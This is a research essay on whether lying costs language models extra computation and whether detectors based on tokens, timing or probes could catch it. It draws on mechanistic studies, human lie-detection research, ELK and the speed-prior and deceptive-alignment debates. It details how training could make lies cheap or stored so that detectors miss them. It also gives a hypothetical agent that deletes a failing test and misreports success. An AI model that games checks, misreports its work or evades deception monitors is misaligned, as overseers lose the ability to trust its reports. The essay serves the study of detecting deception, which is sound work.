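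The researchers then blocked attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions. The formatting markers received the subject of the question ("Australia") at around layer 10 and the instruction to lie at around layers 11 and 12. The final position, which produces the first word of the answer, received the combined result at around layer 13. Blocking any of these steps disrupted the lie. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, showed a similar structure in somewhat later layers.

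Llama's lying depended on few of its 1,024 attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention. Huan and colleagues selected heads one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal reduced lying the most. With 12 heads switched off, the model gave false answers at only its ordinary error rate, even when told to lie. It normally answered the test questions correctly more than 90% of the time and lied about them almost perfectly when told to. In one longer example, the unaltered model was told to make something up and described Jeff Bezos as a line cook from New Orleans. With 20 heads switched off, it correctly described him as the founder of Amazon despite the same instruction.

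The extra step in these experiments may not be specific to lying. The truthful prompts contained only a question, while the lying prompts also contained an instruction about what to do with the answer. The 12 heads might represent the intention to lie, or they might help the model apply an instruction to a question. Switching them off would make the model answer truthfully in either case, because a model that loses track of an instruction to lie just answers the question. An instruction that changes the answer without requiring a lie, such as giving the capital of a neighbouring country, would help distinguish these possibilities.

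The small number of heads also affects how long a cost signal might last. If about 1% of the heads can determine whether the model lies, the extra step is a small part of the model's computation. A probe might learn to recognise this step, but a detector that measures total computation would miss it because it adds no time to a forward pass.

### Reasoning longer can make a model more honest

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) found that making models reason for longer tended to make them more honest, whereas cost-based detectors treat long reasoning as a sign of lying.

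The researchers gave models moral dilemmas with one honest option and one deceptive option. In one, a manager praises you for an analysis that a colleague produced. You can correct the mistake or accept the praise, and honesty will cost you a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each option, either immediately or after it had reasoned for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences or for a length of its own choosing. The main tests covered six models from the Gemma-3, Qwen-3 and Olmo-3 families.

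Without reasoning, the models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time. Reasoning raised the probability of honesty more often than it lowered it, and longer reasoning generally raised it further. Reasoning also made Gemini 3 Flash more honest, but the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. People seem to show the opposite pattern, as time pressure made them more honest in experiments by Capraro and colleagues.

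The content of the reasoning gives only limited support to one possible explanation, that models need time to work out the case for honesty. Yuan and colleagues had another model read reasoning from the largest Gemma model, cut off before it revealed a decision, and predict the decision. The predictions were right for about 97% of the honest decisions but only 53% of the deceptive ones, no better than chance. Reasoning that ended in deception often read like a balanced list of pros and cons.

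The researchers propose that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones, so any disturbance tends to push a model back towards honesty. They tested this by rewording the dilemmas, sampling fresh reasoning for the same dilemma, and adding random noise to the models' activations. All three changed deceptive answers to honest ones much more often than the reverse. On this account, reasoning is another disturbance, since each new sentence gives an unstable answer a chance to change.

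This complicates the use of token counts to detect deception. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers after short reasoning and 1,000 after long reasoning, and deceives in 20% of the short cases and 10% of the long ones. A detector that flags long reasoning would do worse than chance, because it would flag a third of the deceptive answers (100 of 300) and more than half of the honest ones (900 of 1,700).

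This can fit with the results for models told to play a liar, because the two experiments fixed different things. Morales and colleagues fixed by instruction whether the model would lie and measured how long it reasoned, so further reasoning had little chance to change the outcome. Yuan and colleagues set the amount of reasoning and measured whether the model chose to deceive. In a deployed model, both can vary. If temptation leads the model to reason for longer and it often lies anyway, its lies might follow longer reasoning on average. But if reasoning for longer usually leads the model not to lie, the lies that remain could be the ones it told quickly.

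Some of the dilemma results suggest that deception takes more reasoning than honesty. Where reasoning had changed a model's answer, Yuan and colleagues asked the model for a decision after every sentence of its reasoning to see when the answer settled. Deceptive answers first appeared later than honest ones and took longer to become stable. A model that stopped reasoning as soon as its answer settled would therefore write more before deceiving. But the models kept reasoning long after they had decided, so the total length was a poor guide to when they had done so.

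The models in this study recommended deception to someone else, which is different from lying, because a model can sincerely advise a user to accept undeserved praise. The results are better evidence about which kind of answer a model drifts towards than about how much harder it would be for the model to deceive the user.

### Departing from a default and doing a harder task

Several of these findings suggest that honesty is a default for current models, the behaviour they tend towards unless something pushes them away from it. If so, the cost gap could have two parts:

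Δ = Δ(default) + Δ(inherent).

The first part is the extra work of departing from a trained default. It includes detecting that a lie conflicts with the model's usual behavior, checking whether the instruction is a test, and holding back the answer that would otherwise come first. The second part is the extra work inherent in a particular lie, whatever the model's usual behavior. For example, a convincing lie has to fit what the listener already knows, so a model with no story prepared has to construct one that does.

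These parts would respond differently to training. Suppose a developer retrained a model that normally tells the truth about some subject until it usually gave a false answer. Telling the truth would then be the departure from the default, so Δ(default) would become negative. The inherent part need not change, because the lie would still have to fit the same things the listener knows. If the default had accounted for most of the original gap, truthful answers could end up with a higher cost than lies, and a detector that flagged high-cost answers would start to flag the truth.

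The 2012 Sheffield experiment suggests a parallel in people. After training, lying was much harder for participants on questions they had practised answering truthfully than on questions they had practised lying about, although part of that difference existed before the training.

The explanations for the extra reasoning tokens can be sorted in the same way.

| Possible source of the extra work | Type of cost | If lying became the default |
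|---|---|---|
| Working out what the liar's role requires | Neither: it comes from the instruction | Would disappear if no role had to be interpreted |
| Reconciling a lie with honesty training | Default | Would shrink, and might reverse |
| Holding back a truthful answer that comes first | Default | Would shrink, and might reverse |
| Finding the truth in order to avoid it | Inherent, unless the lie is already stored | Could remain for new questions |
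| Choosing a falsehood the listener will believe | Inherent, unless the lie is already stored | Could remain for new questions |

Truth suppression here involves two separate kinds of work, finding the truth and holding it back. To reliably say something false, a model may have to find the truth first, whatever its habits. It only has to hold the truth back if it was about to give the true answer.

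The existing evidence suggests that the extra tokens models use when lying come more from following an instruction and departing from their default behaviour than from lying itself. GPT-OSS used as many tokens in the indifferent role as when lying, even though most of its answers in that role were true. Models given identical questions and roles also differed widely, with lies taking from 1.1 to 3.1 times as many tokens as truthful answers. If the lies themselves had required most of the extra work, we might expect these ratios to be closer, although some models may write out more of their work than others. The lies were also easy, since a model only had to pick a wrong letter and didn't have to construct a story or convince a sceptical listener. These experiments were therefore unlikely to reveal much extra work inherent in lying, and they provide little evidence about how many tokens a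 more elaborate lie would take.

The dilemma study is also consistent with the idea of a trained default, but does not establish it. Yuan and colleagues found that reasoning switched models from deception to honesty on mostly different dilemmas from one model to another. They take this as a sign that the effect depends more on each model's training than on features of the dilemmas. However, they tested only models that had already been through the later stages of training, and they leave open whether those stages make deceptive answers unstable.

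Morales and colleagues propose repeating their experiment on models fine-tuned away from helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which would test the question most directly. They expect such a model might spend little effort on lying, because nothing in its training would oppose it. Ideally the test would use both simple and elaborate lies. If the gap disappeared for both, the default would have been the source. If it disappeared for one-letter answers but remained for stories that had to hold up under questioning, part of the extra effort would be inherent to lying, and a detector could target that part. Developers would also have to rule out a change in how much the model writes, since training that shortens reasoning could shrink the gap without affecting the default.

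Until someone runs that test, finding that lying has an extra cost in a model trained to be honest is only weak evidence that it would in a model trained differently. If honesty training produces most of the gap, the gap will be largest in models that rarely lie and smallest in models that routinely deceive.

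## How a costly lie becomes a cheap one, and which lies cannot

Training could store precomputed lies in a model's weights. It could also make lying as easy for the model as telling the truth without storing any lies. What a detector could still measure depends on how training made lying easier.

### Four ways to close the gap

Suppose again that a model uses 400 reasoning tokens on a typical truthful answer and 500 on a typical lie. Training might teach the model to recall particular false answers from memory. It might make the model more efficient at lying in general. It might change what the model represents as true, so that repeating the falsehood would be an error rather than a lie. Or it might make truthful answers use more tokens, until they match the lies. The table gives illustrative token counts for each case.

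| What training has changed | Truthful answer | False answer to a question from training | Lie about something new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 500 | 500 |
| The model stores false answers | 400 | 400 or fewer | 500 |
| The model lies more efficiently in general | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| The model represents the falsehoods as true | 400 | 400, but no longer a lie | 500 |
| Truthful answers cost more | 500 | 500 | 500 |

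Stored answers hide only the lies that training covered, and can make even those detectable, because recalling a lie may take less computation than working out the truth. If an honest model needs 400 tokens to work out an answer and the model being tested gives a false one after 20, the short reasoning is suspicious. A detector that used this clue would have to flag unusually little computation as well as unusually much, and it would also flag true answers that the model had memorised.

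If a model learned to lie efficiently in general, detectors based on the cost of lying would miss its lies on both old and new questions. The model would still represent the truth, though, so a probe might detect them.

If training changes what the model represents as true, there is no lie for any detector to find. An overseer would have to check the answer against the facts, or against an earlier copy of the model that still gave the true answer.

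Padding truthful answers to the length of lies hides the lies only from someone who compares the model's answers with one another. Anyone who could run the model as it was before training would notice that truthful answers now took 100 more tokens. If 99 answers in 100 are truthful, padding them all to 500 tokens also raises the model's average from 401 to 500, so a developer who rewards short reasoning discourages padding. People can pad their answers with less effort by pausing before they tell the truth, as in the countermeasure studies that Suchotzki and colleagues analysed.

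### Memory in place of work

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether practice stores answers or improves a general skill. Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, argued for storage. On his account, a beginner starts with a general procedure that works for every problem of some type, and her memory keeps a separate record of each one she solves. When the same problem comes up again, she can recall the answer or work it out again, whichever is quicker. Eventually her memory becomes reliable enough for her to drop the procedure. Children learning addition, for example, begin by counting, which is slow but always works, and end up knowing by heart that 4 and 3 make 7.

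Logan's theory predicts that response time falls with practice according to

RT = a + b·N^(−c),

where N is the number of practice trials, a is the fastest time the person can reach, b is how far above that she started, and c is the rate of learning. If c is 0.5, half of the removable time is left after 4 trials and a tenth after 100. Most of the saving comes early, so a liar need not rehearse an answer hundreds of times to get much of the benefit. Response times also become less variable, at the same rate.

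For lies, the important term is a, which Logan suggests may reflect the time a person needs to take in the question and produce a response. That time should be about the same whether the stored response is true or false, so a thoroughly memorised lie should take about as long to tell as the truth. The 16 ms gap that Hu and colleagues measured after training fits this prediction.

Logan expected practice to help little with new problems, because the general procedure need not improve. He contrasted his theory with the view that practice makes the procedure itself more efficient, which should help with new problems as much as old ones. The 2012 Sheffield experiment fits Logan's theory better, because practice had a lasting effect only on the practised questions.

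Memorising also works only if the same question keeps getting the same answer. Someone who tells the police one thing and an accomplice another builds up memories of both answers and may recall the wrong one. On Logan's account, these memories include what the person was trying to achieve at the time, which might keep the two sets apart. Even then, she has to keep track of whom she is talking to.

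### Training written reasoning into direct answers

A language model can memorise answers too, but training can also shorten the procedure it uses to reach them. Two studies from 2024 showed how, though neither mentioned lying. In both, researchers took models that could write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, and trained them to answer directly.

*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) described an "emulator" trained to predict the internal states of a teacher model that reasoned in writing. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a simpler method that worked better. To multiply 12 by 34, for example, their model first learned to write the partial products, 48 and 360, and then the answer, 408 (with the digits reversed, which made them easier to predict). The researchers then deleted the first token of the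 reasoning from the training examples and trained the model to produce what remained. They repeated this until the examples contained only the question and the answer. At each stage, the model had to do slightly more of the work inside its forward passes.

This gradual training taught GPT-2 Small, a model with only 12 layers, to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy. The same model scored 0% when the researchers trained it on questions and answers alone. The gradually trained model answered about 11 times faster than a version that wrote out its reasoning, which took 246 tokens per problem. It had trained on 808,000 problems, and there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers, so it could not have been recalling stored answers and had, in Logan's terms, acquired a better procedure.

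So the limits of human practice may not apply to models. If inventing a lie resembles this kind of calculation, training could make both new and rehearsed lies take little computation.

The method worked less well on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The table shows the percentage that each model answered correctly.

| Model | With written reasoning | After gradual removal of the reasoning | Trained on answers alone |
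|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41 | 30 | 13 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44 | 35 | 17 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 74 | 31 | 28 |
| Mistral 7B | 68 | 51 | 38 |

Written reasoning had raised Mistral's accuracy by 30 percentage points, and the model kept 13 of them after training to work without it. Phi-3 kept only 3 of 46. GPT-2 Small still needed some written reasoning for 11-digit multiplication, but with part of it removed, the model got over 70% right at four times the speed. The training was also fragile. It failed on seven-digit multiplication when Deng and colleagues removed 16 tokens per pass through the data instead of 8. Two nine-digit runs differed only in their random seed, and only one succeeded.

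In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to drop its intermediate text all at once rather than in stages. They had Llama-2-70B-chat answer questions by methods that involved writing intermediate text, and kept the answers that repeated attempts agreed on. They then trained the same model to give those answers immediately, without the intermediate text.

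This worked well for judging which of two replies to a user was better. The slow method, which drew up criteria and scored each reply on them, used about 2,118 tokens and agreed with human judges 49% of the time. After training, the model used 4 tokens and agreed with them 58% of the time. On GSM8K, however, accuracy fell from 53% with written reasoning to 7% after training, about the same as when the model answered directly before training.

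Picking a plausible falsehood seems closer to judging replies than to multi-step arithmetic. If so, a model could learn to do it with almost no written reasoning. A lie that depends on a long calculation, such as false accounts that must balance, would be more likely to still need some written reasoning or to come out wrong. This is a guess about difficulty, since neither team trained a model to lie. The accuracy losses are also specific to the models tested, and stronger models can do more without written reasoning.

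Later methods let the model take intermediate steps, but as internal states instead of words. *SIM-CoT* (2025) compares three of them. Coconut gets its training signal from the final answer, CODI from the reasoning trajectory as a whole, and SIM-CoT from each step, which makes training more stable. A detector that counts written tokens would miss these steps. If each step needs another forward pass, they would still lengthen the response time, so a detector based on timing might keep working after one based on tokens fails. This research aims to avoid written reasoning that uses a lot of compute and is often redundant, so it adds to the unintended optimization pressure on token counts.

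### A cover story of twenty facts

An employee who copied confidential files at the office on Tuesday evening might plan to say he was at the cinema. He prepares answers to 20 yes/no questions, such as whether he went alone and whether he paid by card. If he memorises all 20, each answer might take him no more effort than the truth would take someone who had been there.

A questioner might hope to catch him by combining facts. There are 190 pairs among 20 facts and more than a million possible selections of them, so he can't have memorised an answer to every question of the form "How many of these are true?" He has to work it out, but so does an honest cinema-goer. Write r for the cost of recalling one fact, k for the cost of combining the facts, and e for the extra cost of making up one false answer on the spot. For a question that involves n facts, the costs are:

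| Speaker | Cost of answering |
|---|---|
| Honest cinema-goer | nr + k |
| Liar with no prepared story | n(r + e) + k |
| Liar who has memorised the story | nr + k |

Combining n facts in a question multiplies the unprepared liar's gap by n but leaves the prepared liar's gap at zero. It may also make prepared liars harder to catch, because complicated questions add variation to everyone's costs.

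The gap returns only where the liar has to do something that an honest speaker does not. A question outside the story can bring it back. If the questioner asks where the toilets were, an honest cinema-goer can picture the building, but the liar has to invent an answer and check that it doesn't contradict the other 20. This works only if inventing takes more work than remembering, so the question should be about something a visitor would easily recall. Asking which advertisement came first would be useless, because an honest visitor might search his memory for longer than the liar takes to make something up. Either of them might also say that he doesn't remember.

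Each such question works only once, because the liar's answer becomes the twenty-first fact in the story. A language model can reread that answer for the rest of the conversation. In a new conversation it would have only the original 20 facts, unless it had some memory of the earlier one or its developers had trained it on the transcript.

New evidence can also bring the gap back. If a photograph shows the employee's car outside the office at nine o'clock, he has to explain it while keeping as much of his story as possible. Someone who had lent out his car and walked to the cinema can just say so. Science Focus' *How to actually catch a liar* describes an interview method that uses this, the psychologists Luke and Granhag's "Shift-of-Strategy" approach. The interviewer asks what happened, reveals contradictory evidence bit by bit, and watches whether the story changes. But if the evidence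 is misleading, an honest speaker may have just as much to explain.

The liar may also have to act on the truth while telling the story. Suppose the employee has to answer questions about the film while planning to move the copied files before a search. He needs to remember what really happened on Tuesday to make his plans, but his answers have to fit the false version. A model working as an agent would be in a similar position if it had deleted a failing test and reported that every test passed. It would have to keep working on the code as it is while writing messages that fit its report. The model could not easily come to represent that report as true, because it would then make mistakes in its work.

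Memorising answers in advance cannot make these lies easy. More efficient procedures might, if training improved how a model invents details, revises a story or keeps two versions apart, as it improved GPT-2's multiplication. Lying would still take extra work, but that work might be too small to measure or happen where the signal doesn't capture it.

### Interviews that go beyond the prepared story

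If this analysis is right, human liars should do worse on questions they haven't prepared for. *Outsmarting the Liars* (Vrij, Leal and colleagues, 2009) tested this with pairs of people who claimed to have had lunch together in a restaurant. An interviewer questioned each person separately, starting with questions that liars would expect. The interviewer then asked about the restaurant's layout and the order of events, and had each person draw the restaurant. Pairs of liars agreed with each other less than pairs of truth-tellers did, but only on the unexpected questions. This difference was enough to classify up to 80% of participants correctly, and the drawings were especially useful.

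The result fits the cover-story example, but the researchers measured agreement between two people, not effort. Two liars may draw different restaurants even if each invents one without effort. Agreement might also be a weaker test for language models, because two copies of a model share the same weights and could invent the same restaurant.

Liars may also prepare too much for the questions they expect. *Interview Tactics*, a guide from the Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), reports a study in which liars gave more detail than truth-tellers about outcomes but less about process.

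Rehearsal seems to matter most when the speaker has to construct an account. In *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*, 241 students across two experiments watched videos of people who either described carrying out a simple action or denied doing so. The students found it harder to tell true descriptions from false ones when the speaker had practised them. Practice made no such difference for denials, which lasted only two to four seconds. Practice also made true statements more believable, so it helps honest speakers too.

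Unexpected questions do not always work. In *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, liars planned to install a virus on a networked computer and had a cover story, while truth-tellers planned to install a presentation program. Someone working with the researchers stopped them beforehand and asked about their intentions and how they had planned the task. Neither human coders nor software found a difference in plausibility or detail between the liars' and truth-tellers' answers, and the unexpected questions only produced longer answers. This may be because nobody had carried out the task yet, so truth-tellers had no memory of it to draw on and, like the liars, had to work out any detail the plan had left open.

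Unexpected questions belong to what psychologists call the cognitive approach to lie detection, along with encouraging people to say more and making the interview more demanding. Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017) combined studies of these techniques, 14 of which compared them directly with ordinary interviews. The cognitive approach classified 71% of statements correctly and ordinary interviews 56%. For lies alone, the figures were 67% and 47%, and for truths alone 67% and 57%. (An overall accuracy of 71% cannot be an average of 67% and 67%, so these figures must come from partly different sets of studies.)

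Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018) reanalysed the same data in *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach* and found a much smaller advantage. They objected that the original analysis had mixed judgements by human observers with classifications by statistical methods. Accuracy in the ordinary interviews was also unusually low, which makes any alternative look better. The most favourable results came from the least reliable data.

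Mac Giolla and Luke (2020), in *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy*, looked only at human observers, which avoids mixing them with statistical methods. Their meta-analysis covered 23 studies with nearly 3,000 participants, according to ZME Science's *How to spot a liar*. The table compares the 2017 and 2020 estimates and converts each to the AUROC of a detector with the same accuracy. The conversion assumes equal spreads and equal accuracy on lies and truths, so that accuracy is Φ(d′/2).

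| Estimate | Accuracy | Equivalent AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, ordinary interviews | 56% | 0.58 |
| 2017, cognitive approach | 71% | 0.78 |
| 2020, cognitive approach | 60% | 0.64 |
| 2020, corrected for publication bias | 55% | 0.57 |
| 2020, observers who did not know which cues to look for | 52% | 0.53 |
| 2020, observers who did know | 76% | 0.84 |

The corrected estimate has a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 61%, so there may be no average benefit. The 76% for informed observers is more encouraging. A detector is like an informed observer, because its designers decide what it measures. Mac Giolla and Luke were optimistic about further research, but warned of publication bias, large differences between studies and a lack of work on countermeasures. Liu, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Can You Remember What Was in Your Pocket When You Were Stung*, likewise found a cue that observers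 did not use. Children's willingness to answer unexpected questions helped to separate liars from truth-tellers, but adults who watched those answers judged no more accurately than adults who watched answers to expected questions.

Making an interview harder can expose a liar because people can only do so much mental work at once. Suppose someone can manage 100 units of work, and an honest account takes 60 and a lie 80. Neither causes visible trouble. If another task adds 30 to both, the honest speaker needs 90 and the liar 110, so the liar starts to make mistakes. The added task makes the 20-unit gap visible without widening it. Vrij, Mann and colleagues (2007) followed this reasoning in *Increasing Cognitive Load to Facilitate Lie Detection*. They proposed having people tell their stories in reverse order, and tested this on 80 mock suspects in the first of two experiments. A reasoning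 model can often write more tokens where a person would make a mistake, so added difficulty might not expose it in the same way unless its operator limited how much it could write.

The shortage of research on countermeasures matters especially for unexpected questions, because they stop being unexpected once liars learn about them. A liar who has heard of the restaurant experiment can agree on a sketch with her partner beforehand. Developers could accidentally prepare a model in the same way by training it on transcripts of earlier interviews.

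## Whether a penalty on computation favours honesty or cheap lies

A model under pressure to keep its measured computation low might learn to lie with less computation, as Premise 3 assumes, or it might stop lying. If telling the truth takes less computation than lying, a penalty on computation gives the model a reason to be honest. Which outcome occurs depends on how much reward lying earns and how far training can reduce the computation a lie requires.

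### A toy model

Suppose a lie earns g more reward than the truth because it fools the scoring rule. It also takes δ extra reasoning tokens, and the developer deducts λ for each token. Honesty then scores higher when

λδ > g.

Suppose a lie gains g = 1 point and each extra token loses λ = 0.01 points. A lie that takes 200 extra tokens loses 2 points, so it scores worse than honesty. If training can produce a lie that takes only 20 extra tokens, the loss is 0.2 points and lying scores higher than honesty. The difference in length that the detector measures also shrinks tenfold. With a standard deviation of 100 tokens, d′ falls from 2 to 0.2 and the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.56.

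With the penalty, a lie that takes more than g/λ extra tokens, here 100, loses more reward than it gains. This weakens a detector even if each lie still takes as many tokens as before. If a model's possible lies are spread evenly between 0 and 400 extra tokens and each is worth 1 point, the penalty removes the three quarters that take more than 100. The remaining lies average 50 extra tokens, down from 200, so the developer gets fewer lies but has more trouble spotting them.

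Raising λ to 0.1 would make the penalty for even the 20-token lie exceed the gain from telling it, but it would also deduct 40 points for an ordinary truthful answer of 400 tokens. The model might then skip reasoning it needs to answer correctly. No value of λ would deter a lie that takes no extra tokens.

A KL penalty, which lowers a model's reward as it moves away from a reference model, can keep the model from learning a lie that takes little computation. Suppose that for every 3,000 truthful answers, the reference model tells 150 long lies (200 extra tokens each) and one short lie (20 extra tokens). To tell the short lie every time, the trained model would have to move about 8 units from the reference, roughly the natural logarithm of 3,000. The short lie earns a net 0.8 points, so switching to it completely raises the reward after the KL penalty only if β, the penalty per unit, is below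 about 0.1.

The model doesn't have to switch completely, though. In the best mixture of answers, each answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(R/β), where R is the answer's reward after the token penalty. R is 1 lower than for the truth for the lie that uses more tokens, and 0.8 higher for the lie that uses fewer.

| β | Share of answers that are lies | Average extra tokens per lie |
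|---|---|---|
| Reference model, before training | 4.8% | 199 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 193 |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 165 |
| 0.2 | 1.8% | 23 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 20 |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 20 |

With β at 0.5, the token penalty works as its defenders would hope. Lies become much rarer, and most of those that remain still take a lot of computation. With β at 0.2, the model lies about as often as with β at 1, but nearly all its lies take little computation. With β below 0.2, the model mostly lies.

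This protection depends on how often the reference model already lies. If it told one lie that takes little computation for every 20 truthful answers, β would have to be about 0.27, not 0.1, just to hold lies to half of all answers. The KL penalty also compares only outputs, so it penalises a model for shortening its written reasoning but not for reorganising its internal computation in a way that leaves the text unchanged. It therefore gives less protection to a detector that measures internal computation than to one that counts tokens.

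### A reporter that looks up the truth

The toy model assumes that lying takes more computation than honesty. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examined whether that would hold for a system that understands the world better than its overseers do. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond with plans too complicated for people to follow. Its predictor forecasts what a security camera will show. A plan that ends with someone tampering with the camera can look as good on video as a plan that keeps the diamond safe.

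The researchers want to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They can train it only on cases where people know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. A "direct translator" finds where the predictor represents the diamond and translates that information into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The two disagree only when the video would fool people, which is when the answer matters most.

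A human simulator may not be lying in the strict sense, because it might never look up where the diamond is. It resembles a model in the indifferent role that Morales and colleagues tested. A penalty on computation is poorly suited to discouraging it, because it doesn't do the extra work of finding the truth and then avoiding it.

Christiano and colleagues nevertheless saw a reason to think that penalising computation time would favour the translator. They modelled the human's and the predictor's understanding as Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities. The simulator has to run the human's entire network to answer even one question, while the translator can look up something the predictor has already worked out.

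Their first objection was about the size of the predictor's network. It might have 10¹³ variables, and the translator might have to use a great many of them, while the human's network stays the same size however powerful the AI becomes. If simulating a person took a million steps and translation took one step for every thousand variables, translation would take 10 billion steps, and the penalty would strongly favour simulation.

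The objection isn't decisive, because perfect inference about the real world is impossible. A simulator that does the best inference it can could always improve its answers by using more computation, whereas the translator reuses inference that the predictor had to do anyway. The translator's advantage might grow as the predictor grows.

Christiano and colleagues then pointed out that the training questions might not be hard enough for the penalty to favour honesty. If the simulator can answer them all with a fixed amount of work, a large enough predictor again makes translation slower than simulation. Adding very hard questions helps only if the translator can answer them, and both might be unable to answer a question that depended on breaking a code, for example. They thought this approach more promising than their earlier ones and could not rule out a training set that made it work. They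 would also have accepted less than full honesty. If the best reporter used direct translation as an internal step, researchers might be able to extract that step even if the reporter sometimes gave a different answer.

A variant of the proposal also counts the predictor's computation towards the reporter's penalty. The predictor computes the final video last, so a reporter that needs the video can't answer until the predictor has finished. If a thief takes the diamond early on, the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator needs the video to determine whether it reveals the theft.

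The misleading answer can also take less computation than the honest one. Suppose a skilled thief first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera has been tampered with, a reporter can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, and can give that answer without working out whether the theft happens. In the toy model, δ is now negative, so a higher penalty per token favours the misleading answer more strongly.

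Christiano and colleagues also considered checking the reporter's answers against one another across many situations, much like interviewing two suspects separately. This could make a false story much harder to maintain than the truth. But they suspected that some way of cheating would always exist, and that the work needed to find it might not increase as the predictor grows. They described this argument as far from conclusive. Overall, they thought that penalties on computation give translation a real advantage but do not solve the problem alone.

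Later proposals were vulnerable to disguised simulators. According to *ELK prize results*, a follow-up from the same research centre, if simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, then so is using a scrambled version of the simulator. Training could produce a scrambled simulator that does badly on the tasks meant to reveal it.

### Whether the smallest program can be deceptive

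The computation-time proposal belongs to a longer debate about speed priors. *Loss bounds and time complexity for speed priors* (Filan, Leike and Hutter) describes a speed prior as a probability distribution that gives low probability to strings that cannot be computed efficiently, and credits the original version to Schmidhuber in 2002. In AI safety, the term covers any tendency in training to prefer models that compute less.

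In *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?*, Christiano (2018) considered the extreme case of a minimal circuit, the smallest network of logic gates that solves a given problem. He suspected that such a circuit could not be a "daemon", a program with goals of its own that solves the problem only because doing so currently serves those goals. If a program has to reason its way to the conclusion that it should predict well, a smaller circuit could start from that conclusion and skip the reasoning.

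He did not have a proof. The natural way to get one would be to find a procedure that removes the scheming from any daemon, but the scheming could be mixed in with the useful work, or even encrypted, so that no efficient procedure could separate them. He also thought the question mattered little in itself, because realistic training strongly favours simple programs as well as small ones.

Hubinger (2019) argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that they could be, given two assumptions. The first is that, for some collection of tasks, the fastest approach is to search for a program that does the task and then run it, as machine learning does. The second is that the search finds a deceptive program for one of those tasks. Under these assumptions, Hubinger showed how to combine the collection into a single task whose minimal circuit is deceptive.

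This works because the fastest search does not usually find the fastest program. Suppose a quick search takes 1,000 steps to find a simple program that runs in 50, while a longer search takes 5,000 steps to find a program that runs in 10. The totals are 1,050 and 5,010, so a penalty on the total favours the quick search and the slower program. If simple programs are more likely to be deceptive, as Hubinger believed, the penalty makes selecting a deceptive program more likely.

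Readers of the post challenged the premise. One asked why the fastest solution would search at all when it could have the right behaviour built in. The reader argued that although nobody can write an image classifier by hand, if one exists, running it is faster than rediscovering it. Hubinger replied that built-in answers take up more space as the number of problems grows. He expected something like gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill, to beat a table of solutions at finding the lowest point of any convex (bowl-shaped) function. The reader agreed about tables but still expected direct rules of thumb to beat learning.

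Another reader noticed that the proof uses no property of deception and does not need the assumption about search. The proof shows that if a minimal circuit for a set of tasks misbehaves on one of them, then some single task has a minimal circuit that misbehaves. The converse is trivially true, so the two claims are equivalent. Deceptive minimal circuits are therefore possible if the proof's premises hold, but the premises remain uncertain. Hubinger concluded only that penalising computation could not be a complete solution.

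### Speed, simplicity and stored plans

By 2022 the debate had moved to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because that helps it pursue some other goal later. Hubinger (2022) argued in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that deceptive models are simpler than honest ones but slower. They are simpler in the sense that it takes less information to specify them. An honest model's weights have to specify what its developers want, or at least where to find it, whereas a deceptive model needs only a long-term goal, and almost any will do. Deceptive models are slower because they have to reason from their own goal to the conclusion that they should behave well in training.

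Hubinger doubted that favouring speed would help much. He argued that simple explanations suit real data better than fast ones, so a strong preference for speed makes models worse at new problems. As evidence he pointed to double descent, a pattern in which test performance is worst for models just large enough to fit their training data and improves again as they grow. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), he countered his own argument by saying that the double descent experiments concern a network's total size. He added that developers can vary a network's depth, which determines how many steps it takes in sequence, over a wide range without losing performance.

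The same essay made two objections that apply to lies that take little computation. First, a strong enough preference for speed produces a lookup table, which is fast because it stores its answers. To avoid that, a developer has to reward simplicity too, and a direct translator might be so complex that it loses on simplicity, however much time it saves. Second, a deceptive model with memory doesn't have to work out what its developers want for every answer. It can store the conclusion, so the penalty applies only to looking it up.

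If a model uses 500 tokens to plan a deception and reuses that plan for 10,000 answers, planning adds an average of 0.05 tokens per answer. At a penalty of 0.01 points per token, this comes to 0.0005 points per answer.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) gives the opposing case, and treats the matter as an exchange rate between storage and time. It compares three programs:

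- An honest program stores directions for working out what its developers want, and follows them.
- A simple deceptive program stores only a goal of its own. In every episode, it has to work out that it should play along and what playing along requires.
- A fast deceptive program stores the same directions as the honest one, and also checks whether it is still in training.

The simple deceptive program is shorter than the honest one but slower. The honest program is favoured if the penalty for working out what the developers want every time is larger than the penalty for storing it. According to the essay, this is probably the usual case, because a search has to consider several wrong candidates before it finds the right one. The fast deceptive program is longer and slower than the honest one, but only by the length and running time of its check.

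That narrow margin matters for detectors that look for the extra computation lying takes. The fast deceptive program is the one most like a model with precomputed lies, and the extra amount it uses might be far too small to measure. The essay's reasoning about storage also applies to lies. If recalling something usually takes less computation than working it out again, a penalty on computation time encourages a model that lies to store its lies. The essay warns that the argument fails for systems with memory that lasts from one episode to the next.

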